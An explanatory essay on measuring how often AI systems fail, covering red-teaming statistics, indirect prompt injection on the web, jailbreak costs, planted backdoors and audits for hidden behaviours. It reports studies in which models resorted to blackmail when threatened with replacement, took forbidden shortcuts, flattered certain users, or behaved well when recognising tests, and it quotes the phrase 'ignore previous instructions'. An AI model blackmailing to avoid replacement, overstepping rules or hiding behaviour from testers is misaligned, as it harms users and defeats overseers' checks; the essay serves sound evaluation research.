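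A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the team's original announcement too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate, and blatant failures remained. After about 40 minutes of searching, one researcher found that the classifier considered a passage harmless even though a man's eyes explode in it and he dies instantly. The team suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, even the doubled search time would mostly reflect resistance to one style of attack.

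Language models can also repeat passages from their training data, which matters for copyright and privacy. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 ordinary writing prompts and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches to the outputs. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000, or roughly 170 words. The true rates may be higher, because the web text stood in for training data that the companies keep secret.

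These rates depended heavily on what people asked for. Explanatory writing overlapped with existing text three to ten times as much as creative writing. Asking the models to be creative reduced the average overlap, but they still occasionally copied very long passages. A company that measured only the average could therefore believe it had fixed the problem, even though anyone who looked for long copies could still find them.

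In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used deliberate extraction to recover nearly the full text of two in-copyright books from one of four commercial models, although most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less. Nobody could have worked out the 0.01% from that result, or guessed from the 0.01% that a model had stored entire books. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so they didn't measure the same failure. Both results can matter in a copyright dispute, because the rate of ordinary reproduction affects how much copied text users spread by accident, and extraction is evidence that the model contains a copy.

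The best-known example involving agents is a set of blackmail scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025. Lynch and colleagues gave models jobs in fictional companies and threatened them with replacement, and some models resorted to blackmail. The resulting percentages are the share of a scenario's runs in which a model did so. Estimating how often this happens in real use would require knowing how often real agents face replacement while holding material they could use for blackmail, and whether they behave the same way outside a test, since models sometimes recognise tests.

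The scenarios themselves also came from a search. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, note that Lynch and colleagues listed the changes they had made to bring the behaviour out. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, adapted some of their own 11 test environments from the blackmail study. The first versions of the 11 typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team changed them until some appeared.

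This kind of selection can exaggerate a rate even within the chosen scenario. Suppose a team writes 40 versions of a scenario, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs each version 20 times. The version with the most failures will almost certainly show a rate of at least 5%, and about half the time it will show 10% or more. If the team ran that version many more times, the rate would fall close to 1%. If the team also removed the threat of replacement before those reruns, it might wrongly conclude that the threat had caused the failures.

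Järviniemi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by testing their changes on randomly chosen models and versions of each environment. They also reported how much each feature of an environment raised or lowered the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, and put less weight on absolute rates. They had adjusted the environments until failures appeared, so an absolute rate would have reflected their choices as much as the models' tendencies.

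*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the blackmail study as a high-stakes stress test and uses tasks closer to everyday work. Ten models attempted seven routine computing tasks, such as submitting a job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and the rules forbade the shortcut in five of the task's eight versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases.

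Even 5.1% isn't a prevalence, because the researchers gave all eight versions equal weight. In one version, the official procedure was blocked and only the shortcut could complete the task. That version's rate was 15.7 percentage points above the baseline, so it produced at least 33 of the 86 cases. If official procedures are blocked in fewer than one in eight tasks in real offices, the average there would probably be lower. None of these studies counted cases among agents that companies had deployed.

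### When a success is evidence of a high rate

A successful attack gives some evidence about ordinary use. It proves that the failure exists, which refutes any developer's claim that it couldn't happen. If the input can occur in real use, the prevalence is above zero. A success can also show how severe the failure might be. For example, recovering a whole book is more serious than recovering a paragraph.

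Sometimes a successful attack also reveals a mechanism, but this usually takes further tests. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to make it resist. The model might have a general tendency to protect itself, or it might be easy to steer into almost any behaviour with a suitable scenario. Researchers can start to separate these explanations by adding and removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same. The distinction matters for frequency because a general tendency would be more likely to appear in situations that nobody designed.

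How strongly a success points to a high rate depends on the likelihood ratio:

(chance that this search succeeds if the failure is common) ÷ (chance that it succeeds if the failure is rare)

The new odds that the failure is common are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the failure affects either one interaction in 1,000 or one in a million, and an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is common. The evaluator then learns only that a search found at least one failure. In the first three rows below, the search consists of independent queries drawn from real use. The last row uses made-up chances that a powerful attack program finds a failure.

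| Search that succeeded | Chance if common | Chance if rare | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary queries | 9.5% | 0.01% | 952 | 99% |
| 10,000 ordinary queries | 99.995% | 1.0% | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 ordinary queries | 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Powerful attack program | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% |

A success after a short search of ordinary queries is strong evidence that the failure is common, because such a search would almost never succeed otherwise. A success by the powerful program changes almost nothing, because it would probably have succeeded anyway. The geometry of image classifiers and Wolf and colleagues' theorem are reasons to expect real attacks to resemble the last row, at least where their assumptions roughly hold. (The evaluator would learn much more from the million ordinary queries by counting the failures, since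 there would be about 1,000 if the failure was common and one if it was rare.)

The probability of finding a failure has to cover the whole search. If a team tried 40 scenarios and published the one that worked, the relevant probability is that at least one of the 40 would work. A report that leaves out the failed attempts can make the search look shorter than it was, and so make the failure look more common than the evidence warrants.

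Natural wording makes a success more informative because users are more likely to send something similar. But even a natural 50-word prompt may never appear again word for word. Prevalence depends on the whole family of inputs that cause the failure, which testers can explore by paraphrasing. Suppose a tester rewrites a successful prompt in 20 ways and 12 still work. If one real query in 10,000 makes the same request in some wording, and those queries fail at the same 60% rate, this family alone causes six failures in every 100,000 queries. If none of the 20 had worked, the original success would look more like an isolated failure.

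Paraphrases can mislead when they all keep the same unnatural element. Few customers would send a prompt that asks the model to play an evil character, however it is worded. A better check is to remove the tricks one at a time and see whether the plain request still causes the failure.

When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four models, two continued a book's opening without any jailbreak, while another did so only after more than 5,000 altered prompts in the run on the first Harry Potter book. The successes without a jailbreak are better evidence about what an ordinary user could encounter. But the researchers had asked for the book's text word for word, so to estimate how often users receive such text, we would need to know how often they ask for it.

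## When attacks are part of what ordinary users meet

The query distribution D covers everything a system receives, including attacks. Some people try jailbreaks on public chatbots out of curiosity or malice. Others don't use the product themselves but leave instructions in a web page, an email or a shared file that somebody else's AI agent may read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the agent receives its user's request and the outside text together, with no reliable way to distinguish instructions from data.

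Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If a user makes an ordinary request for an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages. An attack success rate is therefore relevant to everyday risk, but only in combination with the number of attacks people meet.

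### Attack share and success chance

Let a be the share of interactions that contain an attack, s the chance that such an attack succeeds, and f the failure rate in interactions without one. Then

rate = (1 − a) · f + a · s

This is still prevalence, with D split into two parts. In the formula, s is the average of p(x) over the attacks in real use, weighted by how often each attack occurs.

Suppose that one interaction in 100,000 contains an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed. Attacks then cause one failure in ten million interactions. A system with 100 million interactions a day would receive 1,000 attacks and fail on ten of them. If f, the failure rate without attacks, is one in a million, the system also has about 100 other failures a day, and attacks cause only about a tenth of the total. If f is one in a billion, attacks cause nearly all failures.

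Ten a day is an average, and the failures may come in bursts. Anthropic points out that, if the attack works, one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. A company could go 89 days without a successful attack and then have 900 on the ninetieth.

### Adversarial and benign users

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues from Microsoft's red team, draws a related distinction between an adversarial user, who uses jailbreaks and similar tricks to get harmful content, and a benign user, who triggers it by accident. They consider the benign case "probably worse", even if the content is the same. They don't explain why, though they complain that most safety research assumes adversarial intent and so overlooks accidental failures. A likely reason is that the benign user didn't ask for the content and may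 be in a bad position to deal with it, whereas the attacker wanted it and worked to get it.

Their own tests included such users. In one, the testers played people in distress, including someone who talked about self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their genders. They sent each prompt 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures. Failures like these can happen without an attacker, so they belong to f.

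The ranking probably doesn't hold for every kind of failure. If a model gives competent help with a weapon, someone who worked to get that help is more worrying than someone who got it without trying.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user who meets the failure. An estimate of how often ordinary users meet failures should therefore include successful injections but exclude users' own successful jailbreaks. This exclusion can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that one interaction in 1,000 is a user's own jailbreak attempt, that 10% of these attempts work, and that all other interactions fail once in a million. Failures then occur in about one in 10,000 interactions overall, but in only one in a million for users who don't attempt jailbreaks.

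### Counting planted instructions

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, which keeps a public copy of much of the web. The search used 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Many matches were false alarms, since tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases. After checking, the researchers kept 12,075 of 27,860 matches. The matches they kept were on 9,676 pages.

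That is about eight pages per million. It is a lower bound, because searching for a list of phrases misses disguised instructions and many in other languages, and the archive includes little content that requires a login.

It also differs from a, which is a share of interactions, because an agent may read dozens of pages for one task and none for the next. If an agent read 20 pages picked at random from the archive for each task, about one task in 6,200 would include a page with a planted instruction. Real agents don't pick pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000. Rates were raised for job listings and shopping, even on some popular sites, and fairly low for banking and air travel. An agent that screens job adverts therefore probably encounters more planted instructions than one that books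 flights.

Some of the instructions never reach the model. Cases from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, and about half of these were in HTTP headers, the technical data that a server sends with a page. An agent that is given only the page's text won't receive them.

The value of *a* also depends on the type of failure. In 55% of cases, the planted instruction was to produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 cases were attempts to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 were traps to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only 13, on ten pages, were attempts to extract secrets or a system's private instructions. Even if all ten pages came from the Common Crawl archive, that would be one page in 120 million, so *a* is roughly a thousand times smaller for data theft than for planted instructions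 in general.

In April 2026, Google reported similar findings from its own scans of Common Crawl, including pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts by site owners to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft looked like experiments, and Google saw no sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025 at scale. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covered 584,107 files that websites provide for AI agents, and found prompt injections in "a few" of them.

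All three surveys covered public websites. An attacker targeting a particular victim would more likely use an email or a shared document, which none of the surveys could count.

Outsiders can't easily count users' jailbreak attempts because the companies hold the logs. The requests that Arena picked from real conversations give a very rough idea of how common such attempts are. If each request came from a different conversation, at least one conversation in 245 contained a dangerous request. But that figure may include dangerous requests made in plain words, which aren't jailbreaks, and miss jailbreaks that look harmless.

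Companies can also search their logs for successful attacks, which gives a rough estimate of a · s without measuring a and s separately. After a researcher publicised a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage. According to SecurityWeek, the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of successful attacks such a review would catch.

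### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the planted instructions that the researchers had found. They took 100 distinct instructions, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. Commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small downloadable models did so in 4.2%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway.

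Across all models, the instructions worked in 3.9% of runs when the model received plain text, but in only 0.2% when it received the server's complete raw response. The raw response contains clues that the text was hidden from human readers. It is also much longer. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, mostly because the page didn't fit into the model's memory, so the 0.2% partly reflects runs that failed rather than models that resisted.

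If an instruction on a page has a 0.6% chance of success, the agent that reads 20 random pages per task would follow about one such instruction per million tasks, and most of those it followed would produce nonsense rather than theft. This figure is rough because it rests on five successes and because the test counted each distinct instruction once, whether it appeared on one page or on thousands.

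Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with much better attacks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since announced a newer version. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1, with and without the company's safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks reused from public contests | 0.1% | not reported |
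| Coding, earlier attack program | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

At 1,000 attacks a day, these values of s would mean anywhere from 0 to 569 failures a day for the same model. The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios but different versions of the attacker, a program from Gray Swan. The company had trained one version for longer and on more varied attacks.

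In the coding tests, the attacker had already practised on the test scenarios, though against earlier Claude models, and it had 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated tries make it more likely that someone notices. In the browsing test, Anthropic chose environments where the model always came across the attack, which is sensible for measuring s but sets a to 1.

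The safeguards are separate from the model. One kind inspects what the agent has just read and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the browsing test, another kind blocked dangerous actions. In an earlier browsing test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with its new ones. An attack success rate measured on the model alone can therefore be several times higher than the rate for the finished product that people use.

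A safeguard built for another purpose can also raise s. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it sent about 64% of requests there, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter didn't divide the requests at random, so the older model may have received the more dangerous ones. Even so, the 57% chance that a planted instruction works may not apply to someone whose coding work never sets off the filter.

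### Attackers change both numbers

The attacks in circulation are much cruder than Gray Swan's. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions, and that 99% simply told the model to drop its task and do something else. Jailbreaks seem to be crude too. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten ones circulate on online forums far more widely than the strings of text that researchers produce by optimisation. They also cite a study of 100 phishing pages that got past a detector, in which the attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

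*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teams should model attackers more realistically, by asking how many malicious users there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are dealing with, and whether they can keep trying. Companies can ban users and patch weaknesses, so an attack that needs unlimited attempts isn't realistic against a commercial service.

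This suggests that s is usually lower for attacks in circulation than for an expert's adaptive attack. But crude attacks can work very well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often did as well as optimised ones, and sometimes better. One model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. They think real attackers avoid methods that take more resources because basic ones still work on most models. If developers block the basic ones, some attackers will give up and others will probably switch to something better, so a low s measured on this year's crude attacks may not last.

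The attack share changes too, partly because people copy what works. One template in the web survey, an order to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, nearly always on only one page of each. Either many site owners copied it or a few people control many hosts. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would triple the number in a year. But many planted instructions are old. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds of the archived copies already contained one. Others disappear quickly. By January 2026, about a third of those placed in ordinary page elements were gone.

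Attackers also choose their target and timing, so an average over the web can be badly wrong for one company. If a firm's support agent reads messages from anyone, a single person can send it a thousand attacks in an afternoon, perhaps on the day a new version comes out. For that firm on that afternoon, *a* might be one in ten.

Publishing an attack can raise a and s together. Take the earlier example, with 1,000 attacks and ten failures a day, and suppose someone posts a new technique. Attacks rise to one interaction in 10,000, or 10,000 a day, and 30% of them succeed. The system now fails 3,000 times a day, although nobody has changed the model. Then the developer blocks the technique and s drops to 0.1%. Curious people keep trying it, so attacks stay at 10,000 a day, but failures fall back to ten. An evaluator who multiplied the old attack share by the new success rate would have predicted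 300 failures a day at the peak instead of 3,000.

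## What a failed attack leaves open and what it supports

When testers attack a system and find no failure, either the system has no reachable failure or the testers missed one. The chance of a miss depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that it would find a reachable failure if one existed. Detection power is low if the testers send each input too few times, choose the wrong kind of input, reuse attacks made for other systems, or rely on a program that gets stuck. It can be practically zero if someone has hidden the failure on purpose.

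### Too few tries or the wrong input

A tester who sends an input only once can miss failures that it sometimes causes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small downloadable models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, including one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they took one greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

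| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B answered only five requests harmfully under greedy decoding, and repeating that test wouldn't have revealed more failures because greedy decoding gives the same response every time. With random sampling, the model answered about 232 requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. If a failure's elicitation probability p(x) is one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

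The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

Another model judged the answers, since nobody could read 3.13 million responses from each model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even if none did. Errors that frequent are unlikely, because the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests. If its false alarm rate was the same for every model, false alarms could affect at most 17.9% of requests, far less than the 74% with a flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B.

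Testing one wording of a request many times can miss failures that another wording causes more often. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that one wording causes a failure once in 100 tries and another once in 100,000. A tester who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure with the first wording but only a 0.1% chance with the second.

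A test may also miss a failure because it leaves out the type of input that triggers it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the automated text attacks of the time rarely worked on a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. But altered images easily made similar models that accept pictures produce harmful text. A clean result on text would therefore have been weak evidence about a product that lets people upload images.

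Some failures depend on who seems to be asking. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. An AI agent investigating these models through ordinary chat rarely detected this. When the agent had a tool that gets a model to write the user's side of a conversation, the models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

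A model that recognises tests creates the same problem on a larger scale. If it behaves well whenever a request looks like a test, no such request will expose the failure. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Fixed attacks and stalled searches

Many evaluations reuse a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier systems. A developer can block every attack in the collection and still leave the system open to a slightly different one. An adaptive attack, designed or adjusted for the particular system under test, is much harder to withstand. Three groups of researchers have tried adaptive attacks on published defences that had done well in their developers' tests.

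*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented 13 more, although their developers had tried to test them adaptively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) fully or substantially broke 12 defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under the new attacks.

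In total, 32 of 34 defences failed at least partly. The 34 aren't a random sample. Few people publish a defence that fails its own tests, so the count doesn't show that the developers' tests were useless. If 60 teams had each built a breakable defence and their tests had caught 80% of them, the other 12 would still have passed and been published. But readers see only published defences, and those that passed their developers' tests have usually turned out to be breakable.

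Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, rather than how much computing power that would take. They think filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. A defence that fails against an expert may therefore still prevent some failures in ordinary use.

The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a coding agent had withstood all 720 attempts in a test with 72 fixed scenarios. In 2026, the same agent failed in 60% to 80% of runs in an outsider's small test, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The outsider ran three variants five times each, so the percentages are rough, but a single confirmed success is enough to show that a failure is possible.

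An attack program can also get stuck even though a failure is within reach. Many programs choose each change to the input by measuring which one would bring the output closer to a failure, and they stop making progress if that measurement is misleading. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on this effect, so these defences hindered the attack programs without removing the errors.

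Several signs can reveal a stalled search. A program that may change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image, so a success rate below 100% means the program isn't working properly. Athalye and colleagues also consider it suspicious if a larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate, if random guessing finds errors that the program missed, or if an attacker does better with less information about the system.

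Carlini and colleagues tested two attack programs for text more directly. The programs succeeded in at most 8% of cases against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. The researchers then tried the programs on cases where they knew a successful input existed because brute force could find one. The programs failed to find those inputs too, so their low success rate against Vicuna was no evidence that the chatbot was robust. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still considered programs that rely on this kind of measurement unreliable for text.

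### Triggers hidden on purpose

The person who trains a model can plant a backdoor, a failure that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient search can find certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on a sample of applications. But the company has planted a backdoor, and it secretly tells paying applicants which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank always approves the loan.

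Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can verify without the key. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The trainer starts with an ordinary classifier, h.
2. The trainer adds a check on some inconspicuous digits of each input x, which tests whether they form a valid signature for the rest of x.
3. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives h(x).

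To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester without the key must forge a signature. If no efficient program can do that, no efficient tester can find such an input. Suppose a forger must get 128 binary digits exactly right. Someone who had made a billion random guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. The holder of the key can turn almost any application into an input on which the classifiers differ, in one try.

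This is an extreme version of model A, the hypothetical model with one bad prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs with the trigger must be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise the bank would notice a loss of accuracy. Honest applicants would therefore almost never set off the backdoor.

The theorem assumes a dishonest trainer with a secret key, and testers who can run only efficient algorithms. The version with signatures also assumes that testers can only send inputs and read the answers, since someone who read the classifier's code might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple types of network, one built on random Fourier features and the other with a single layer of random units. A trainer can hide a backdoor in these networks even from someone who has the complete network and its training data, by tampering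 only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof does not cover large language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. To install a trigger rule this way, the training procedure must learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a tester still looking for the first one doesn't have, so the result doesn't show that testers would notice the backdoor.

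Cryptography doesn't hide accidental failures, so testers have a better chance of finding them. But the signature construction refutes the general claim that enough outside testing would eventually find every failure.

### How much a failed search should change a belief

Let r be the probability, before the search, that a reachable failure exists, and let d be the search's detection power. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

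r · (1 − d) / (r · (1 − d) + 1 − r)

The numerator is the chance that a failure exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there was nothing to find. Here are the results for several starting probabilities:

| Detection power d | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 17% | 64% |
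| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a reachable failure exists should drop to 17% after a failed search with a detection power of 0.8, but only to 44% if the power was 0.2. For a new defence of a kind that other people have nearly always broken, 90% may be a more sensible starting point. A reachable failure would then still be more likely than not, even after a failed search with a power of 0.8.

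The experiments by Nasr and colleagues give a rough idea of how often attacks find a failure that exists. More than 500 contest participants collectively broke every scenario, so a failure was reachable in each one. Fixed attacks broke none of these scenarios. On a selected subset, an automated adaptive search succeeded 69% of the time. If these rates held elsewhere, a clean result from the automated search would reduce a 50% probability that a failure exists to 24%, and a clean result from the fixed attacks would leave it at 50%. Both rates apply only to failures that people can find, not to those the contestants would also have missed.

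Several failed searches are stronger evidence than one that no failure exists, if the searches tend to miss different failures. Ten independent searches with a detection power of 0.2 each have a joint detection power of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all ten find nothing, a 50% probability that a failure exists falls to about 10%. If one search always misses the same failures, running it ten times lowers the probability only to 44%, the same as running it once.

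The formula gives the probability that a failure is reachable, not how often it happens. If testers draw inputs at random from real use and find no failures, they can also put an upper limit on the frequency of failures, but a failed adversarial search provides no such limit.

### Measuring detection power with planted failures

Testers can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many a search finds. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two different methods, which gives four models for each behaviour.

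The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions a model, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another model decides that one of the guesses is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The last column uses the success rate as d and a starting probability of 50%.

| Audits | Success rate | Probability left after a failed audit |
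|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
| Most successful tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| Easiest type of model, average over tools | 51.3% | 33% |
| Hardest type of model, average over tools | 22.2% | 44% |

These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it identified one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. With some of the other tools, it found that opposition in 14 or 15 of 16. So a search's chance of finding a failure depends on the failure, and repeating the ordinary chat audit would have been a poor way to find the opposition to regulation.

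More access didn't always help. A tool that alters a model's internal calculations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

These rates may be too high for failures that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour can leave traces that make it easier to find than a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training. They also adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. They measured the behaviours with only 50 scenarios per model, written to bring those behaviours out, so the success rates don't apply to a response that occurs once in a million tries.

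The scoring is also generous. The benchmark checks guesses against a known answer, but a real auditor with ten guesses would have to work out which of them, if any, was true. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

Other differences could make the rates too low. A more capable agent would probably find more, and people might too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. That would be a detection power of 75%, but with only four teams the true value could be from about 19% to 99%.

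The main results also come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. To find d for a different system, an evaluator should ideally plant failures in that system that are about as rare as the failure of concern and are triggered by similar kinds of input.

### Results relative to a budget

Evaluators can also report how much an attacker would have to spend to find a failure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) explains how FAR.AI calculates this in dollars. FAR.AI looks for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. It builds attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested four leading models of July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert.

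| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and goes through the candidates in random order. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100. The expected cost is roughly

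price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

with an upward correction if the successful attacks are minor variants of one another. For chemical weapons and Grok 4.5, this comes to $102. An attacker who skipped the quick screening would spend $719 to find the same thing. The cost therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as on the model.

When no candidate works, there is no finite estimate of how many are needed for a success. Timm and colleagues then assume three successes, roughly the largest expected number compatible with finding none at 95% confidence, which gives the bound of $14,200. This bound depends heavily on the size of the test. If they had tried 10,000 random attacks against the same safeguards and again found nothing, it would have been about ten times higher.

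The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker would pay less. If three in 1,000 candidates worked, half of all attackers would succeed within 231 candidates, for less than about $10,000. The same share of 100 million possible combinations would be 300,000 working jailbreaks, so many could exist despite the clean results.

All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, which Nasr and colleagues used to break many defences. FAR.AI's article *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore says that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The expert's attacks still add some evidence, because they were 12 and 26 times as likely as random ones to work against the two weaker models, but none of the 500 worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

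The random attacks also produced no universal jailbreaks in biology, even against the two weaker models. The grader may be part of the reason, because it missed 23.6% of successful responses overall and 33% of those in biology when checked against human reviewers. If it missed a third of the successes of a perfect biology jailbreak, the measured success rate would be about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly across jailbreaks, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But missed successes still make the whole search less likely to detect universal jailbreaks.

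Dollar costs also change whenever a company changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* instead measures the attacker's effort in computing operations. It found that safety training raised the total computation needed for attacks but left some categories of harm much easier to reach than others.

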